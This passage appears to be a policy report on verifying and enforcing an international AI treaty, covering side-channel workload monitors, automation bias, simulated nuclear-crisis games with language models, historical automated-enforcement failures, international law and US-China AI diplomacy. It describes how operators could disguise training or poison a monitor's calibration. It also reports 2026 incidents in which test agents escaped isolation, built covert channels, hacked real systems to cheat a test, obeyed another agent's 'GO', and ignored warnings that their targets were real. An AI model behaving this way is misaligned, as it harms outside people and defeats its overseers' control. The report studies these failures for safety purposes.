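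A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The hardest to detect mixed small training updates into long stretches of inference. A classifier trained on other disguises caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule for the brief dip in power that each update causes. However, they wrote that rule after studying the disguise, and a violator would look for a new one.

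Kimpson (2026) tried another approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording the work an operator has declared and flagging anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

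One false alarm in 8.8 hours is still a lot for a large site, because 10,000 chips with such monitors would produce more than 1,000 an hour. The estimate is also rough, because the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms while it was answering requests, but with so little data the true rate during that work could be as high as six an hour. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared, so an honest owner who started mining cryptocurrency without declaring it would probably set off the monitor too.

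### From the laboratory to an uncooperative site

Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The version trained on disguises flagged every window in which a model was reading a prompt, although this is legitimate work. The version trained without them flagged only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one hidden training run. Both studies used the same type of chip and the same model of probe, though they processed the signal differently. Because accuracy dropped sharply between two similar laboratory set-ups, it cannot be assumed to hold at a hostile site with thousands of unfamiliar chips.

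An operator can also sabotage the monitor while inspectors are setting it up. Kimpson's method needs a recording of honest work on the operator's own chips, and part of that recording is used to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of that part stopped the monitor from detecting the best-hidden run. The monitor raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem, and if inspectors had tested it with undisguised training, it would have worked almost perfectly.

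Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and make repeat visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that this kind of classifier needs an update, with access to the operator's code, whenever a new type of work with its own signature appears. If the classifier finds a mismatch, inspectors would review the code to see whether the operator broke the rules or the classifier is out of date. These error rates therefore apply only where the owner lets inspectors in, and none of them applies to an undeclared building.

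### People who trust a wrong machine or ignore a right one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. People may follow wrong advice, such as when an official accuses an innocent site that the monitor flagged. They may also overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it. The opposite bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice that they should trust, as they may after many false alarms.

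In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

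Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. This understates the adviser's influence, because an adviser that is correct at random agrees with people in about half the rounds and gives them no reason to switch. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, people switched in about 46% of disagreements. The earlier comparison of automatic action with human review assumed that humans catch 90% of false alarms. If reviewers recognised every false alarm at first but then switched as often as these participants did when the adviser disagreed, they would catch only about 54%.

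People with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch to match the AI. Their predicted chance of switching was 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Telling participants that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised the rate by only about two percentage points. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches by those with the least background in AI corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

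These participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in because fairly junior staff would identify aircraft in practice. That argument doesn't extend to treaty officials, who would be specialists with days or weeks to study a case.

### Experts with an AI adviser

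Medical studies come closer to that situation because they involve trained people doing familiar work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Twenty-nine of those changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

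The study's rate of automation bias is therefore about 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so experts who were right and faced a wrong AI must have deferred to it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change the overall rate but made the resulting errors larger.

Trials with language models have asked whether a doctor and an AI together do better than either alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them:

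- Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.
- In a second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.
- Everett and colleagues (2026) had the AI give its opinion either before or after the doctor's. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but again not clearly the AI alone.

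So a treaty body can't assume that adding a person to an accurate machine makes the final judgement more accurate. But these trials measure average accuracy on cases where the doctor and the AI usually read the same description. A treaty official could also gather evidence that the monitor didn't have.

Reviewers matter most when the machine is consistently wrong in one direction, for example because its builders made it harsher on one country's data centres. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from a deliberately biased AI. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't eliminate the effect.

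### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Early experiments give governments reason to hesitate before letting AI decide, even if human reviewers are unreliable. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

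In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

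Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself. The 14% for GPT-5.2 comes from two games, and in both an accident turned an already severe choice into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game.

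Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios rather than varying them separately, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result still matters for testing enforcers, because breakout time is a deadline. An AI that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might act very differently when a covert project appears to be weeks from success.

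Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. An enforcing AI would sometimes have to make a similar concession by restoring a data centre it had wrongly shut down while the owner's government was threatening it, but Payne's games don't test that case.

Reading a model's reasoning might not give much protection either. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. The model's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, where nuclear use begins, they were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time.

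Nothing real was at stake in these games. The models were trying to win, and they were instructed to play leaders with particular personalities, some of them risk-takers. Newer models may behave differently. An enforcer that could only suspend chip licences also couldn't take most of the actions in the table, so the games are better evidence against giving a general-purpose model broad powers than against using a narrow automatic rule.

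### When human review adds independent judgement

According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Treaty officials couldn't examine thousands of sites before the monitor did, but they could review its alarms blind. In the earlier model, a sweep of 5,000 sites produced about six alarms. The treaty body could mix those six files with six from sites the monitor had cleared, and ask officials to judge all twelve without knowing which ones the monitor had flagged. The cleared sites would also let it measure how often its officials accuse a site when no machine has prompted them.

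Explanations help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task unaided. If a monitor supports an accusation with a fluent page about the shape of a power curve, which is hard to check, the page may only make the accusation seem better founded.

Expertise and motivation also matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine relied on online workers with no stake in the task. In all four that found no bias, experts did work that resembled their own jobs. The few of the nine that also used experts in this way found much weaker evidence of bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the strength of the bias appears to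 vary with accountability. In a treaty body, accountability could strengthen or weaken the bias. For example, an official who expects blame for a missed AGI project, but none for a wrongful shutdown, has good reason to approve every alarm.

A reviewer also needs information that the monitor didn't use, as Petrov had from the ground radars. On this evidence, human review can add independent judgement if trained officials gather some information themselves and form a view before they see the monitor's. If they only read the monitor's file while a veto window runs out, they will probably repeat many of its mistakes.

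## Automated enforcement and autonomous AI agents in real use

Some machines already act before a human reviews the decision, and hardly anyone objects. A nuclear reactor can become dangerous faster than its operators can react, so a protection system shuts it down automatically, which engineers call a reactor trip. Many reactors use four separate sensors to measure each quantity, such as the core's power or the pressure of its cooling water. If two of the four readings pass a fixed limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds.

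A false trip may stop the owner from generating electricity for a day or more, while a missed trip could damage the core. In terms of the earlier model, C is small, L is large, and humans would often act too late.

Automatic safety systems and human operators have both failed at nuclear plants. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor correctly shut itself down within seconds and the emergency cooling started automatically. The operators misread the situation and cut the cooling back, and part of the core melted. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the automatic shutdown failed because two switches stuck, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

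### Trading halts

US stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, the year after a severe crash. Under the current rules, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies after 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day.

As Covid-19 spread, the automatic halt triggered by a 7% fall stopped US trading on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Automatic halts had stopped the whole US market only once before, in 1997. On the first three days, the index closed below the level that triggered the halt. On the fourth, it recovered slightly and closed about 5% down. Nobody can tell how prices would have moved without the halts, but trading restarted after 15 minutes each time, and the halts left no damage to repair.

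Badly chosen limits can make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were close together, traders had a reason to sell quickly after the pause, before the market shut. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. A developer that expected its chip licences to lapse might similarly rush to finish a training run.

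Reactor trips and trading halts depend on a number that people can check against a published limit. The response is short and easy to reverse, and everyone affected knows the rule beforehand. Neither a trip nor a halt involves an accusation, and plant operators have little reason to fool sensors that protect their own reactor. A cap on a declared data centre's power use could work in much the same way. Enforcement against the undeclared building with the cooling towers would depend on an inference about what its computers were doing, and a guilty owner would try to make that inference wrong.

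### Patriot missiles in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

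Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) explains how the second error happened even though commanders had tightened control after the first. Batteries were keeping their launchers on standby. An officer ordered one battery to make its launchers ready because a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, though there was none. She hadn't ordered the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

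The losses were obvious at once, but explaining them took much longer. The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the software defined a hostile missile too broadly for the threat in Iraq. It also criticised the crew's training and thought the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many earlier exercises, so part of the fault was years old. The inquiries blamed a chain of failures rather than one person.

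The board also said Patriot had probably stopped all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. That gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly plane, so even a very low error rate was enough to kill three people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong much more slowly. From 2015, the government compared the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system spread the annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

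Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. She truthfully reported no income in those months. Averaging her earnings over the year would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the system would flag A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits and demand that she repay the benefits.

The scheme ran for more than four years. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against individual debts, but the government didn't appeal, which kept the question out of the higher courts. Officials stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before they conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people accused. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from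 some 433,000 people.

The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020, and another A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct.

Robodebt had a simple numerical trigger, and its debts could in principle be reversed. However, the number didn't measure what the law required, and people had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from years before. An automatic suspension under an AGI treaty could go wrong in the same way if the mine's owner had to prove that no AI training had taken place. Each innocent owner might eventually get the power back, but the same rule would keep leading to false accusations against others.

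### AI agents that attacked real systems

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out many steps without a person approving each one. In 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had attacked real people or systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The table gives the earliest known unauthorised act in each case.

| Organisation running the tests | First known act | Discovery | How it came to light |
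|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2026 | July 2026 | A security alert, three days after the victim had disclosed the break-in |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | July and August 2026 | A search of old test records |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | An alert about unusual data traffic |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to the test they were taking. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

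An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a server failure in early July didn't know how serious this was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but many continued attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. An enforcer rewarded for stopping forbidden projects could also do harm while pursuing a score its owners never intended.

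In one exchange, an agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. A treaty enforcer made up of many agents would need a way to verify that an order came from someone authorised to give it.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described break-ins at three organisations. Another Anthropic report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. The agents were told in their test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

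Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A more capable model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most of the replays that Anthropic ran.

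Anthropic's second search used automated monitoring on a large scale. A filter first scanned about 481 million records and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, but finding known incidents doesn't show how many others it missed.

AISI's case differed because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it.

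Those 10 runs don't give a reliable failure rate, even for similar tests, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

### Whether warnings stopped the agents

In October, Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of the attack on the software project. Anthropic restarted the test from just before the attack. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

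Warnings worked much better before the attack began than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the 83% fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

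*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes AISI's own experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. Repeatedly editing its progress summary to state that the target was a real person didn't lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This looks less hopeful than Anthropic's result for early warnings, but the two teams used different set-ups, which may explain the difference.

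Suppose an enforcing AI had begun disabling the computers in the undeclared building when officials discovered that the building was a cryptocurrency mine. If the AI behaved like Mythos 5, sending it the proof might not stop it. The officials would need a way to cut off its access without having to persuade it.

A second AI might not help either if it relied on the first one's account of events. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's human investigators made a similar mistake in July, when they largely accepted the models' claims to believe they were in a simulation. In September they concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Monitors that blocked dangerous actions as they happened did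 reliably catch the behaviour.

### How far these tests resemble enforcement

These agents were instructed to break into computers, not to enforce rules. The usual safeguards were off, and some of the tasks may have had no legitimate solution. It is unclear when AISI's agents understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, so its incidents aren't examples of an AI trying to seize power.

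The cases therefore provide little evidence about a simple program that suspends expired chip licences, but they are more relevant to an enforcer that disables data centres by cyberattack. That enforcer would need the same hacking skills and an instruction to use them, and its owners would have to remove filters that block attacks.

A careful treaty body would at least define the permitted targets, which Anthropic's test instructions didn't do. Defining them might help with some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic gave it clues that the attack was unauthorised.

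Newer models don't consistently behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of an impossible task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, paused some training and restricted internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is a weaker test than catching a new kind of attack, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this attack to improve its monitoring.

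OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic. An automatic shutdown would resemble a reactor trip, since the company would be stopping its own computers and could restart them, whereas a treaty enforcer would be stopping someone else's.

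AISI is tightening its network controls and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic has introduced live blocking, added tests based on the incidents, and set security requirements for outside companies that test its unreleased models without safeguards.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the tests. Outside investigators have had limited access so far. Two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which the two organisations can extend. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation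 of such an incident could take weeks or months.

It also remains unclear who is liable. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew its source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face made the attack public, and Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. If an enforcing AI had attacked a government's data centre by mistake, that government might have spent those five days deciding which rival to retaliate against.

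## What laws, governments and publics accept

A government whose data centre had been attacked by an enforcing AI would ask what right anyone had to send it. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Many Australians paid what Robodebt demanded even though the scheme had no legal basis, and a fair tribunal can issue rulings that everyone ignores.

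### Consent, accountability and appeal

An enforcer's right to act depends largely on whether the people subject to it consented, whether they can appeal, and whether anyone answers for its mistakes. Suppose the undeclared building with the cooling towers is a cryptocurrency mine. Under a detection-only design, the host country accepted inspections when it joined the treaty, named officials decide the case, and the owner can object before anyone acts. But these protections depend on the council's rules as well as on having humans in charge, because a council of two great powers could ignore a mine owner in a small country just as completely as a machine could.

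Autonomous enforcement can also rest on consent, if states accept the system when they sign the agreement. Accountability is harder to establish, because no official decided to shut down a particular building, and those who wrote the rule may have left office. The owner can appeal only after the system has shut the building down.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation already lets people usually refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under most of the exceptions, they can still ask for a human to intervene. The right belongs to individuals, so a company couldn't use it to refuse an AI system's decision about its data centre.

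### Force against a data centre abroad

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. A strike that breaks this rule is illegal whether a president orders it or an AI launches it.

Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an armed attack is imminent, but training a model isn't an armed attack. Lawyers often cite an 1841 letter in which US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation", and a project with months to run would not meet that standard. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Governments haven't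 agreed to a looser standard than imminence, though someone who thinks an AGI could kill everyone may find it far too strict.

The Charter also forbids *threats* of force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening to use force is illegal whenever using that force would be illegal. An enforcer that bombs covert projects can deter them only if its owners announce it, and that announcement could be an illegal threat.

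Milder responses may not count as force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of physical force. The table applies that test to four responses.

| Response | If the host state hasn't consented | If it consented in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to renew a chip licence | Usually lawful, unless another agreement requires renewal | Lawful within the treaty's terms |
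| Shutting chips down remotely for a while | Probably not force, but possibly a breach of sovereignty | Lawful within the treaty's terms |
| Destroying chips by cyberattack | Probably force | Disputed if the state now objects |
| Bombing the building | Force | Disputed if the state now objects |

A state that never joined a treaty hasn't consented to enforcement under it. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets members act against projects outside the agreement, but the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, so the article couldn't make a strike on such a project lawful. The Security Council could make the strike lawful by authorising it, even in advance. Any permanent member could veto the authorisation and, unless the Council had set an expiry date, could later veto ending it.

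States can also respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the violator comply. Under rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, countermeasures can't involve force, must be proportionate, and should be reversible where possible. The state must first ask the violator to stop, though it doesn't have to give notice of its plans in urgent cases. These rules favour suspending a licence over destroying a chip. They also make it hard to justify an enforcer that acts before anyone has contacted the accused government.

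### Who answers for the machine

The Commission's rules make a state responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. An AI isn't a legal person, so if a US agency ran the enforcer, a wrongful attack would count as an act of the United States. A state that takes countermeasures over a breach that never happened does so at its own risk, and an error by the monitor would be a poor defence. If the United States and China ran the enforcer together, the victim could hold either responsible. If a treaty body ran it, the body itself might be liable, but it might have little money for compensation.

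In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting liability. Even with humans in control, it took eight years to settle who should pay. But investigators could question the crew about why they fired. If an AI had made the decision, they couldn't have relied on its explanation.

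### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That is broader than the pledge, under which AI could still help to analyse warnings as long as a president made the decision. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who hesitated to use AI in nuclear command, credits even this narrower pledge to "years of quiet dialogue" between unofficial experts, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

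Similarly, the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI shouldn't compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. For other weapons, a Pentagon directive of January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further, voting 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for resolution 80/23. The resolution, proposed by Mexico, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear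 weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so the nuclear weapons states have accepted no new duty.

The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes against the resolution didn't mean they favoured automatic launch. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the American vote to a wider dislike of international limits on AI. The US delegation complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". An AGI treaty would be such a regime whether its AI systems reported to humans or enforced it by themselves.

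### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a domestic power to stop dangerous AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to restrict or shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The government would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so the company would carry out a human official's order.

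The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include an AI sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The response must be proportionate, and the secretary must report it to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to answer, and if the secretary doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. So even when a human makes the decision, the owner may have to argue for restoration after the loss. But the bill identifies who made the decision and lets a court review it.

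The bill would do little against a covert project. It covers companies that offer an AI system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a secret project has no customers. The department could change these definitions by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it.

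Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said the power was far more likely to be misused or cause unexpected problems. He also fears that companies would meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety.

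Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the new Congress meets in January. He will then join the House leadership, which should help the bill if it has to be reintroduced.

### What the United States and China have agreed since September

In late September 2026 the two governments announced an AI dialogue, due to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

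The AI incident channel planned by the US and China is meant more for reporting accidents than for making accusations. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover cases such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, says each government would first need to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. If an enforcing AI attacked the wrong data centre, such a channel could help the AI's owners admit the mistake before the victim retaliated.

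In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had established their AI dialogue, and that he expected it to cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But as of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

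Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published account says only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. It mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

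If the two governments mean what Bessent described, an AI that bombed data centres by itself would break the understanding, but one that suspended chip licences probably wouldn't, because that isn't a military action. It's less clear whether a pre-authorised rule would break it, since nobody has explained whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

Trump's statements on regulation are mixed. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said after the meeting that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A warning channel can operate despite that disagreement because it binds nobody, but a treaty with inspections would need much more support.

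### What pollsters have asked

Polls show broad support for limits on AI, though the answers depend on the question.

| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Control AI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever |
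| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed |

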